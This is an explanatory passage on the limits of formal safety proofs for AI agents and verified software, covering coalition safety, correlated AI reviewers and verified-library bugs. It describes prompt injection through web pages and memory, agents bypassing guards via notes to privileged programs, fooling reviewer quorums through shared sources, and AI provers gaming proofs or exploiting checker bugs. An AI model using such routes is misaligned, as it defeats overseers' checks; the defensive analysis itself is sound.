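The car also could do little to avoid the collision. Exponent calculated that it would have had to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when the pedestrian landed in its lane, but it began braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. To do better, it would have had to respond to the first collision, some two seconds earlier. Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even then, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. A model that allowed for such an event would have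 helped only if the car also drove slowly enough, or kept far enough away, to respond to it.

After the impact, the car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. It had classified the impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept it from recognising this. Like the tank's low gauge, these were errors in the car's own information, and declaring more agents would not have corrected them.

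### Other parties in an AI agent's environment

The proofs for language-model agents assume effect exclusivity, which covers only the AI's own effects. Even if a guard is on every path from the AI to a folder, other people and programs can still write to that folder.

Suppose a framework allows an agent to read files in /work and has just approved /work/report.txt. Before the framework opens the file, another program replaces it with a link to /home/letter.txt. The agent reads the private letter, but the recorded path still begins with /work, so the invariant that Moon and Varshney proved about paths in PocketFlow would still hold.

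Sterling's budget has a similar weakness. If an employee pays $30,000 from the company's account by telephone and nobody records it, the meta-agent can still approve $80,000 of purchases against a $100,000 budget. The recorded total is within budget even though the actual total is $110,000.

In each case, engineers can write down what the proof relies on and look for a mechanism that enforces it.

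| What others can change | What the proof relies on | Who could break it | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | No change between check and use | Any program with write access | A lock, or a private copy that the guard checks and then uses |
| Spending records | Every payment appears in them | A colleague who pays another way | A separate account that only the guarded component can use |
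| Credentials | Only the guarded component holds them | An administrator who issues a second key | Control over who can issue keys |
| The agent's memory | Each entry has a correct label of origin | Anyone whose text the agent saves | A component that attaches the label and that the AI cannot bypass |

Text that the agent retrieves from the web can change what the AI proposes, but a proof that holds for every proposal already covers that. The proof can fail if the guard itself depends on text that others can edit, such as a list of approved recipients in a shared document. Proofs that rely on a link between the AI's history and its proposals, as in Zhong and Zhu's two-server example, can also fail, because text on a web page could lead the AI to make a proposal that breaks the link.

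Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey how such failures spread. They divide an agent system at five interfaces: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. A contract at each interface limits the trust, authority, capability and state a message may carry across it, and a violation occurs only when a message exceeds those limits. The survey classifies each failure by the first interface whose contract it violates and treats later violations as propagation.

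A malicious web page violates the contract between system and environment when the agent treats the page's text as an instruction. The instruction can then lead to a tool call, pass to another agent, or enter stored memory and take effect in a later session. An agent missing from the model can also create a channel that the model omits. For example, if the AI leaves a note that a colleague or a more privileged program acts on, the harmful effect bypasses the AI's own guard. Jing and colleagues conclude that robustness at one interface does not guarantee the safety of the system, and observe that many benchmarks still test one interface at a time. Their survey covers the routes that researchers have studied but does not measure how often failures follow those routes in deployed systems.

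The environment can also respond to whoever is acting, as when a website treats AI browsing agents differently from humans. This violates the assumption in Baheri and Wei's risk bound that the environment behaves the same way regardless of the controller. The site is then an agent with its own policy, but the model represents it as a fixed set of frequencies. An exact proof still holds if its model allows every possible response.

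### Listing who can act

All these remedies depend on knowing who can change the state. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, set out a procedure for working this out for a single action, such as producing one digital signature:

1. List the components and powers involved, including updates, credential recovery, maintenance and emergency overrides.
2. Group everything under shared control into one trust domain. Three approvers whose credentials the same administrator can recover count as one domain.
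3. List every route by which the action can happen, and the domains each route needs.
4. Discard any set of domains that contains a smaller sufficient set.

In one example, a signing appliance's normal route needs two domains, one that issues the command and one that checks it and signs. A third domain, which installs updates, can load maintenance firmware and produce the signature alone, without passing the check. A diagram of the normal workflow would show the first two domains in control and omit the third.

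Wu and colleagues also apply the procedure to a signing device made by their employer, Havenlon. Signing normally requires five domains: the computer that sends commands, the holders of two required signatures, a chip that checks requests and a chip that signs. But the checking chip accepts replacement certificates from the computer, and they found no separate approval step for this. The computer can therefore install certificates for keys it holds and supply both signatures itself, which leaves only the computer and the two chips as required domains. The analysis relies on internal source code that outsiders cannot inspect, and it does not establish whether the shipped device has a way around the checking chip.

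Wu and colleagues state that their results hold only relative to the powers listed. An omitted debugging port, recovery process or shared administrator can add a route or merge two domains that looked independent. They do not prove that every method has this limit, but a calculation based on an inventory cannot establish that the inventory is complete. If two devices have the same written inventory but one has an unlisted debugging port, the calculation receives the same input and gives the same answer for both, although the inventory is complete for only one.

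Engineers can do better by examining the device itself, for example by searching its entire firmware for instructions that trigger a signature. That search can be complete for the firmware, but it doesn't cover the chip, the factory that loads the code, or a technician with physical access. If the search were extended to cover these, somebody would still have to declare where it stops.

If someone discovers a route missing from the model, the finding that the commanding computer cannot sign alone may no longer hold, although the finding that the updater can sign alone remains true. Safety claims are usually like the first finding in that they rule something out.

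## Safe agents that are unsafe together

Suppose the tank has two AI agents, each with its own inlet and its own correct copy of the original filter. The level is 94 litres and each agent proposes adding 6. Each filter reads 94, calculates that 94 + 6 is at most 100, and opens its valve, so a minute later the level is 106 litres.

The owner's inventory lists both agents, and the owner has a valid proof for each, but each proof covers only a tank with one inlet. In Jones's terms, each filter relies on no other water coming in, which the other filter doesn't guarantee. Somebody has to prove the property for the coalition, meaning a set of agents whose actions are considered together, whether or not the agents intend to cooperate.

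### Splitting the headroom or filtering the sum

Let h = 100 − ℓ be the headroom at the start of a minute. One repair is to split the headroom equally, so that each filter executes a proposal only if it is at most h/2. The two inflows then total at most h, so the level stays at or below 100 litres. Another repair is to replace both filters with a single one that receives both proposals and executes them only if u₁ + u₂ ≤ h. The table gives the level after one minute, starting from 94 litres.

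| Proposals | Two original filters | Split headroom | Filter on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 and 1 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 6 and 0 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 6 and 6 | 106 | 94 | 94 |

The filter on the sum permits every safe pair of proposals, while the split blocks many of them. On a graph with one proposal on each axis, the safe pairs fill a triangle, and the pairs that the split executes in full fill a square with half the triangle's area. The loss is clearest when one agent is idle, because the other can still use only half the headroom each minute.

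In exchange, the split needs no link between the filters. With a filter on the sum, both valves depend on one component, and one agent can shut out the other by proposing 200 litres every minute. Taking proposals one at a time, as Sterling's meta-agent does, prevents this, although an agent that always goes first can still use up the headroom.

The split assumes that both filters read the gauge at the same moment. If they read it at different times, the level can pass 100 litres, because the gauge doesn't show water that a filter has approved but the valve has not yet delivered. Suppose the second filter runs half a minute behind the first, and each valve delivers its water evenly over a minute. From 94 litres, the first filter allows 3 litres. Half a minute later the level is 95.5, and the second filter allows 2.25. After a full minute the level is about 98.1, and the first filter allows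 another 0.9. But 1.1 litres of the second agent's water has yet to arrive, so the level reaches about 100.2.

A fixed quota removes the timing assumption. The owner gives each agent 3 of the 6 litres, and each filter counts what its own valve has delivered. The drawback is that neither agent can use the other's leftover water until the owner resets the quotas.

### Capabilities that combine

Agents can combine permissions as well as quantities. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another can send e-mail to anyone but cannot read the records. If the first can pass text to the second, the pair can leak the records.

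*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models such cases as a directed hypergraph, which consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule makes its results available once all of its preconditions are available. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is A together with everything the rules can produce from it. The computation starts with A and, in each round, adds the results of every rule whose preconditions are all present, until nothing new appears. In Spera's example of a travel-booking system, two starting capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the traveller's profile, lead to all twelve capabilities in five rounds. The last to appear is a discounted package, which needs a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance.

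The designer also lists some capabilities as forbidden. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe, and the proof needs only three capabilities. Let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be

{u₁, u₂} → {f}

The closure of {u₁} is {u₁}, because the rule also requires u₂. Likewise, the closure of {u₂} is {u₂}. Both sets are safe, but the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}.

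Individually safe agents can be unsafe together only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had one, any capability a coalition reached would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. Some member of the coalition holds that starting capability and could have reached the same result alone.

### Testing a coalition

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when it loses any one of its capabilities. Spera proves that a coalition is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. If the pool contains one, the pool is unsafe, because extra capabilities never shrink the closure. Conversely, if the pool is unsafe, we can remove capabilities one at a time as long as the remaining set is still unsafe. When no more can be removed, the remaining set is a minimal unsafe set.

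If engineers have a list of the minimal unsafe sets, they can test a coalition in time proportional to the length of the list multiplied by the total number of capabilities the agents hold. But the list can be enormous. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and there are two ways to obtain each, 41 rules produce more than a million minimal unsafe sets. Computing the closure of the pool directly is much faster in this case, taking time proportional to n + mk for n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each.

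The definition lets us quickly decide whether a given set of capabilities is minimal unsafe by computing the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each capability left out in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that is eleven computations. This conflicts with Spera's statement that the decision problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets, however, can take exponential time.

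In this model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, so if the pooled capabilities of all the agents are safe, a single check clears every smaller coalition. If the pool is unsafe, someone still has to find out which agents must not work together. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analysed a five-agent model by hand, without an experiment, and found that 10 of the 31 possible coalitions could violate a required property, although no single agent could.

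The model is crude in that capabilities never run out and the rules contain no amounts or times. An extra capability can only add to what a coalition can reach, so the model cannot represent an agent that makes the others safer, as a filter on the sum of two inflows does. For the tank, the model could include a rule that two inlets lead to an overflow, but it could represent either repair only by deleting that rule. The list of rules also has to be complete, like every list in a declared boundary, and each new tool may add to it.

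### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how often real tasks involve rules with several preconditions. At least one such joint dependency appeared in 383 records (42.6%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, where an automatic procedure inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which comes with dependency labels.

The 42.6% figure suggests that a check that ignores joint preconditions would misrepresent many ordinary tasks, but it does not measure harm. Most joint dependencies are presumably harmless, as when a travel agent needs both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest combination. Spera did not mark any capability in these records as forbidden or connect the records to any real incident. The figure also does not show how often the preconditions belong to different agents, which is what a coalition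 failure requires. Spera acknowledges that the automatic procedure may count too many or too few dependencies, and results from two further benchmarks were still pending.

### An older result about secrets

Spera concedes that the failure is "not a new mathematical observation" and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. One earlier result concerns noninterference, the requirement that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that systems can each satisfy a version of this requirement and still leak secrets when connected.

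The chapter *Multilevel Security* in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering describes a device with this problem. It takes two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit R. It sends R to a secret output and H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R to a public one, where ⊕ is addition without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The public bit by itself reveals nothing, because R is random. But if a wire connects the secret output to the second secret input, then H₂ = R, and the public bit becomes H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R, which equals H₁. The wire looks harmless because it joins one secret channel to another.

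Feedback of this kind is the main difficulty. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described restrictiveness, a property that holds for connected systems if it holds for each of them. But the condition that several practical security tools enforce can fail when two systems that satisfy it run in parallel, as Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*.

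These results resemble Spera's theorem but involve a different kind of property. Spera's theorem concerns a safety property, which a single run can violate. McLean (1994) explains in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that confidentiality properties like noninterference cannot be judged one run at a time. They require that other runs were possible, so that an observer cannot work out the secret input. Removing runs from a secure system can therefore make it insecure, which cannot happen with a safety property.

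The textbook's "cascade problem" is closer to Spera's case. Under an old rule for military computers, a machine with a certain security rating could handle data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret. No machine could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret data. But if engineers connected one machine of each kind at the Secret level, the pair handled data from Unclassified to Top Secret, although each machine obeyed the rule.

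### Two conditions and one drain

The two tank agents always had a safe option, which was to add nothing, but sometimes no such option exists. Suppose the tank is full and again has an inlet that nobody can shut and a drain that just keeps up with it, but the drain empties into a basin that is also full. One engineer proves that a controller can keep the tank from ever overflowing by leaving the drain open, and another proves that a controller can do the same for the basin by leaving it shut. Both proofs are correct, but the drain can't be open and shut at once, so either the tank or the basin will overflow.

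He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, give the general form of this problem. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of states that satisfy each condition. Let Viab(K) be the set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system in K forever. Then

Viab(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ Viab(K₁) ∩ Viab(K₂)

and the set on the left can be much smaller. For the tank and basin it is empty, because water keeps arriving and both containers are finite.

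Ordinary invariants don't have this problem, because if every step a system can take preserves K₁ and every step preserves K₂, then every step preserves both. The two controllers' proofs establish only that each condition has some action that preserves it, and the two actions may differ. He and Yu's remedy is to compute one set of safe states for all the conditions together and check every action against it. For the tank and basin, this calculation would show before installation that no controller can succeed and that the basin needs its own outlet.

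Their main example is a database with several copies, one of which, the primary, accepts changes. If the primary stops answering, it may have crashed, in which case an agent should promote another copy. But it may still be running behind a broken network link, and promoting another copy would then create two primaries with conflicting data. Their system promotes a copy only if this is safe under every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out. Whether the promotion is safe therefore depends on where the evidence comes from.

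### Reviewers who share a source

Designers often have several AI reviewers vote on risky actions. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, all three will approve the same dangerous action one time in a million. If their errors all come from the same faulty reading, all three will approve it one time in a hundred.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to count such hidden common causes. Engineers list the faults that could mislead reviewers, including each reviewer's own mistakes, and work out which reviewers each fault can reach. The "structural epistemic cut", κ, is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If three votes out of five are enough, and three reviewers use the same data source, κ is 1.

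Adding reviewers doesn't help if three votes are still enough, because the faulty source still reaches three reviewers. Requiring all five votes helps because, if the other two reviewers share nothing, a wrong approval then needs at least three faults: the bad source and a separate error by each of those two. Separating the sources also helps. If an action needs m votes and no fault reaches more than r reviewers, κ is at least m/r, rounded up.

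In one test task, an agent proposes deleting a database copy that is still handling three queries. A monitoring service wrongly reports that there are none. Three reviewers who see only this report all have reason to approve the deletion. If two of them instead see the network traffic and the database's transaction records, they have reason to reject it and can outvote the third.

He and Yu simulated reviews in which two of three votes were enough to approve an action and one source was faulty. Three different models sharing that source approved 96.8% of unsafe actions, while a single model consulted three times with separate sources approved 6.7%. He and Yu chose the simulated reviewers' error rates, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence about real models. They describe 120 test tasks for real models but report no results. The 6.7% figure also excludes faults in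 the model itself, which would affect all three votes.

A high κ is only as reliable as the list of faults used to calculate it. Discovering another shared source can lower κ but never raise it, and reviewers with nothing in common can still make the same mistake by coincidence. Software engineers found something similar when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and ran them side by side. The programs often failed on the same inputs because the teams worked from the same specification and found the same cases difficult.

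Discussion among reviewers can make their errors more alike. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu) treats N reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. In their mathematical model, each round of debate moves every reviewer towards the group's average opinion, so ρ and the equivalent number of independent reviewers both approach 1.

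### Contracts that fit together

Engineers don't have to verify every combination of components from scratch. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) points out that general theories of composition exist for safety and liveness properties. Spera's theorem shows only that checking each agent's own capabilities is not enough.

Engineers can also use contracts, which work like Jones's rely- and guarantee-conditions. Each contract has an assumption A and a guarantee G, and G must hold whenever A does. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give a standard rule for combining two contracts, (A, G) and (A′, G′). The combined guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The combined assumption, slightly rewritten, is

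[(A ⇒ G) ∧ (A′ ⇒ G′)] ⇒ (A ∧ A′)

The surroundings must ensure that both assumptions hold as long as both components keep their contracts. If the first component's assumption A holds and its guarantee G implies the second component's assumption A′, the surroundings no longer have to ensure A′.

Their example is an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. The vehicle guarantees that its speed at the next step will be within 0.5 m/s of the command. One of its assumptions is that the supervisor will always eventually command it to move again. The supervisor guarantees this only if the road is always eventually clear again, with neither an urgent condition nor a milder warning. No component can guarantee a clear road, so this remains an assumption about the traffic.

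An earlier version of the braking example assumed only that the urgent condition and the warning would each keep ending. Both assumptions hold if the two conditions alternate forever, but then the road is never clear and the car may never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assumed that both conditions would be absent at the same time.

Guarantees must not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose one agent promises to add water if the other does, and the other makes the same promise. Each guarantee matches the other's assumption, but both agents can keep their promises by never adding water, so the two contracts don't guarantee that any will flow.

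For safety properties, two agents' guarantees can rely on each other without circular reasoning if each depends only on the other's earlier behaviour. Suppose both agents behave well in the first minute, and each behaves well in any later minute as long as the other behaved well in every minute before it. By induction, both then behave well in every minute.

Splitting the headroom avoids circular reasoning. If the gauge is exact and both filters read it at the same time, each filter guarantees an inflow of at most h/2 whatever the other does, and the other needs no further guarantee. The argument assumes nothing about either AI, because the filters provide the guarantees, but it does depend on the number of agents. If a third agent arrives with a filter of the same design, each of the three may add 3 litres to a tank at 94, and the level can reach 103.

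## What went wrong in software that had been verified

Ordinary software offers better evidence of where verified systems fail than the accidents in Warsaw and San Francisco do. Programmers have written databases, compression programs and cryptographic libraries with machine-checked proofs, and other people have searched some of them for faults. They found faults in unverified code next to the verified part, in specifications, in the runtime (the software a finished program needs to run) and in the tools that check proofs. Proofs about language-model agents depend on all of these too.

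### Unverified neighbours

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that clients get consistent answers. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading the code and running it with simulated network and disk faults.

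| Part at fault | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | A duplicated message makes an old update overwrite a newer one |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeats a condition that the program has just checked |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

(One sentence in the paper counts four bugs in verification tools, but the paper lists three, which is the number that makes the total 16.)

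Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request. When a request arrived in pieces, the server tried to interpret the first piece and crashed. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it emptied the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

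Chapar's developers replied that their consistency guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model assumes. They were right, but the network did not behave that way. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the theorem Ĝ was true and the assumption A was false. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols the servers use to reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to program, and found none.

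*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me in April 2026, describes a more recent search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The experimenter deleted the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent look for bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. Fuzzers are programs that feed software enormous numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes.

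In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. They found one in Lean's runtime, and they also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file has a header that lists the size of its contents. The reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size, so a 156-byte file with a header listing exabytes of data could crash it.

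Faults in a cryptographic library can do more damage. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm, describes several faults of this kind:

- On some processors, libcrux used a replacement for a missing instruction, and the replacement passed on the wrong arguments. The same seed then produced different keys on different computers.
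- A 32-bit counter numbered encrypted messages. After about 4.3 billion messages it would return to zero and reuse numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read messages.
- A verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a damaged message. An unverified wrapper around it turned the error into a crash.

Cryspen's co-founder replied to the criticism a week after it first appeared, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan accepts that bugs turn up in wrappers and platform-specific code, and considers this normal. HACL\*, an older library that Bhargavan helped to write, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code in C. In nine years of use, its developers had to correct a specification twice, but users more often found bugs in the unverified code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody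 had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and invited people to look.

### Wrong and missing specifications

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported three faults. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them. Expanding a number y means computing 3,329 · y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program that discards remainders can round correctly by adding half the divisor before it divides, so here it should add half of 2ᵈ. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the shortening step, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

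The other specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. In both cases the running code was right and the specification was wrong, so users were not harmed. But the code did not match its specification, so proving that it did would have been impossible.

Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's specification was too weak. An IronFleet client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the server should carry out the request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it, so the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of consistency left it to the application to handle repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this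 clear.

SP1 Hypercube had several kinds of specification fault. It runs a program written for RISC-V, a public processor design, and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct. To do so, it records each step as a row of numbers that must satisfy a set of equations. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 processor instructions in Lean. Each theorem was meant to show that if a row satisfies the equations, the step it records agrees with the official RISC-V specification.

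Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counts complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Three of the others had no theorem. Six had theorems that relied on unfinished proofs, and four of those six also used the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with one that loads a single byte. Another theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy that assumption, so the theorem was true but applied to no rows, as with the empty list of tool calls in PocketFlow.

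The last of the 11 was a jump instruction. A RISC-V processor adds two numbers, clears the lowest bit of the sum and continues from the resulting address. For a sum of 1,001, that address is 1,000. SP1 didn't clear the bit and required the sum itself to be divisible by 4, so it couldn't produce a certificate for 1,001, although the program was valid. The theorem didn't cover this case because it assumed a sum divisible by 4.

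Removing that assumption would not have been enough to expose the bug. The theorems state only that accepted steps are correct, so a system that accepts no steps satisfies all of them. To catch the bug by proof, the engineers would have had to prove Gopinath's lower bound, which guarantees that SP1 can certify every valid run. An ordinary test suite caught it instead, and Succinct corrected the instruction in its next release.

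A language model then helped find the contradictory assumption and the wrong load instructions. It listed every theorem with its assumptions and compared them with the RISC-V specification. Once someone had removed the contradiction, the intended theorem was easy to prove, which showed that the instruction it covered had already been correct.

### A proof for one client

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project, OSS-Verify, with the company Theorem. Many libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small programs that turn a fuzzer's random bytes into calls to the library's functions. OSS-Verify uses these harnesses as specifications, so no one has to write new ones.

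*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a compiler combines a library and a harness into one program and adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Claude then writes a proof in the proof language Rocq that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the patched version. Because an agent could make the proof trivial by removing the difficult code, the scoring penalises patches, and the system logs them for audit. Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, typically about 600,000 lines each, and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

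The proofs cover a program compiled for RISC-V, running as a single thread under a model of Linux. They don't directly cover the same library compiled for a phone, where different code may run, as happened in libcrux. Lim and colleagues are more concerned about the harness, which usually makes one fixed series of calls, so the proof covers only a single client.

They constructed an example to show what this can miss. A library lets a client open a block of data and read it in pieces. It tracks the current position and should shorten any request that goes past the end. By mistake, it compares the request with the size of the whole block instead of the part that remains. Suppose the block has 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, and a client asks for 40 bytes twice.

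| Read | Position before | Request | Correct limit | Limit applied | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 64 | 64 | 0 to 39 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 64 | 40 to 79 |

The second read copies bytes 64 to 79, which are 16 bytes of memory outside the block. But the harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. When a read starts at position 0, the remaining part is the whole block, so the faulty comparison gives the right answer. The theorem that the harness never crashes is true for every input, but any client that reads twice can still trigger the fault.

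In Jones's terms, the proof relies on the client calling the library in this one way, and nothing makes other clients do so. Calling the functions in random order would not help, because some orders are illegal. If a client reads from data it has already closed, for example, the crash is the client's fault.

Lim and colleagues therefore propose a verification harness that can turn input bytes into any sequence of legal calls. In their example, one byte selects open, read or close, and the next supplies a size. The harness tracks whether anything is open and skips any illegal read or close. Some input makes the harness read 40 bytes twice, so until someone fixes the library, nobody can prove that this program never crashes.

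AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 of the libraries, using ordering rules they extracted from code and documentation, and the researchers checked the results by hand. On average, the original harnesses mention 22.1% of a library's functions and the new ones 89.3%. For the compression library zlib, the figures are 58.0% and 93.2%. These percentages do not measure how many call orders or argument values a harness covers, because a harness can mention every function and still make only one series of calls.

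The proof is meant to cover every well-behaved client, but the example harness does not quite do that. It keeps only one block open at a time, although Lim and colleagues write that the library allows several. It also sets the size of each read to a remainder after division by 64, so it never requests the full 64 bytes that the rules permit. The proof would miss a fault that requires either several open blocks or a 64-byte read.

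The new harnesses also have no proofs yet. A prover can follow one fixed series of calls, but for arbitrary sequences it needs an invariant that every legal call preserves, such as "the position never exceeds the size of the block". Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as a challenge to others, and testing with them has already turned up new bugs.

### Runtimes and translators

The memory fault in the lean-zip experiment was in C++ runtime code that Lean programs use to store arrays of bytes. To store n bytes, this code reserved n + 24 bytes. It kept the sum in 64 bits, so a very large n made the sum wrap round to a small number. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, for example, it reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them. According to kirancodes.me, every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the fault.

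In lean-zip, the number n came from the same unchecked file header that caused the crash. To prove that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, the programmers would have had to add a check, which would have prevented both failures. Other Lean programs would still have depended on the faulty runtime.

Verified code can also run out of memory while computing a correct result. One function in Verdi's verified code lists the entries a lagging server has missed. It calls itself once per entry, and each call takes up some memory until the list is complete. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, this memory ran out and the leading server crashed. The function was computing the right list, but the proof did not cover memory use.

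Translators are also part of the trusted base. Cryspen's programmers write libcrux in Rust, and a tool called Hax translates it into F\*, the language of the proofs. If Hax changes the meaning of a line, the proof is about a different program from the one users run. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines Hax itself. In it, Kobeissi describes the result as "verification that is performed but covers less than it appears to cover". Moon and Varshney's agent framework depends on a translator that works in the opposite direction, from verified Dafny to Python.

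### Proofs that nobody checked

The third fault that Symbolic Software reported in libcrux was a false lemma, a step in a larger proof. The function involved extracts 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma stated that its results always fit in one bit. A programmer had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit version and left the bit width at 1.

A proof checker should reject this, but none had examined it. The build settings classed the file as slow and by default accepted its proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated build that changed the default. The project's documentation still listed "yes" under correctness for the file, although a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status. The build also skipped the proofs that would have exposed the two wrong specifications. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code had to pass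 verification again, which cannot have been true of these files.

Kobeissi's firm sells audits and Bhargavan's sells verified software, so both have an interest in the dispute. Bhargavan's original claim still holds in a narrow form, because none of the three faults made the running code wrong. But a customer who read "yes" in the documentation would have expected a checked proof. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same five types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they documented their limits, whether their automated builds ran the proofs, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

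IronFleet's tools could also report success without a proof. Its build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It would then pass any program, even one that asserted something false. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible files. Fonseca and colleagues noted that none of the serious tool bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

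In July 2026, a bug came to light in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. On 25 July, a public repository appeared with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it and reported no extra assumptions, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Three days later, a programmer traced this to a missing check in the kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected and shows that the kernel could be made to accept 0 = 1. Any other statement can be proved from 0 = 1, including that a filter is safe.

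Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix on 28 July, and it was in the next day's test build. Brossard advised anyone who used Lean for security to recheck existing proofs with the corrected kernel. This is enough to find any proof that fails and therefore never established its theorem. Proofs that pass are still as reliable as they were.

The fault was also very unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith, since someone had to construct the false one deliberately. That is less reassuring when an AI writes the proofs and gets credit for each one the kernel accepts. De Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." A second checker is still worth having, but Nanoda accepted the false disproof, which shows that two separately written programs can miss the same error, as He and Yu's reviewers can.

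### How the searches shaped the findings

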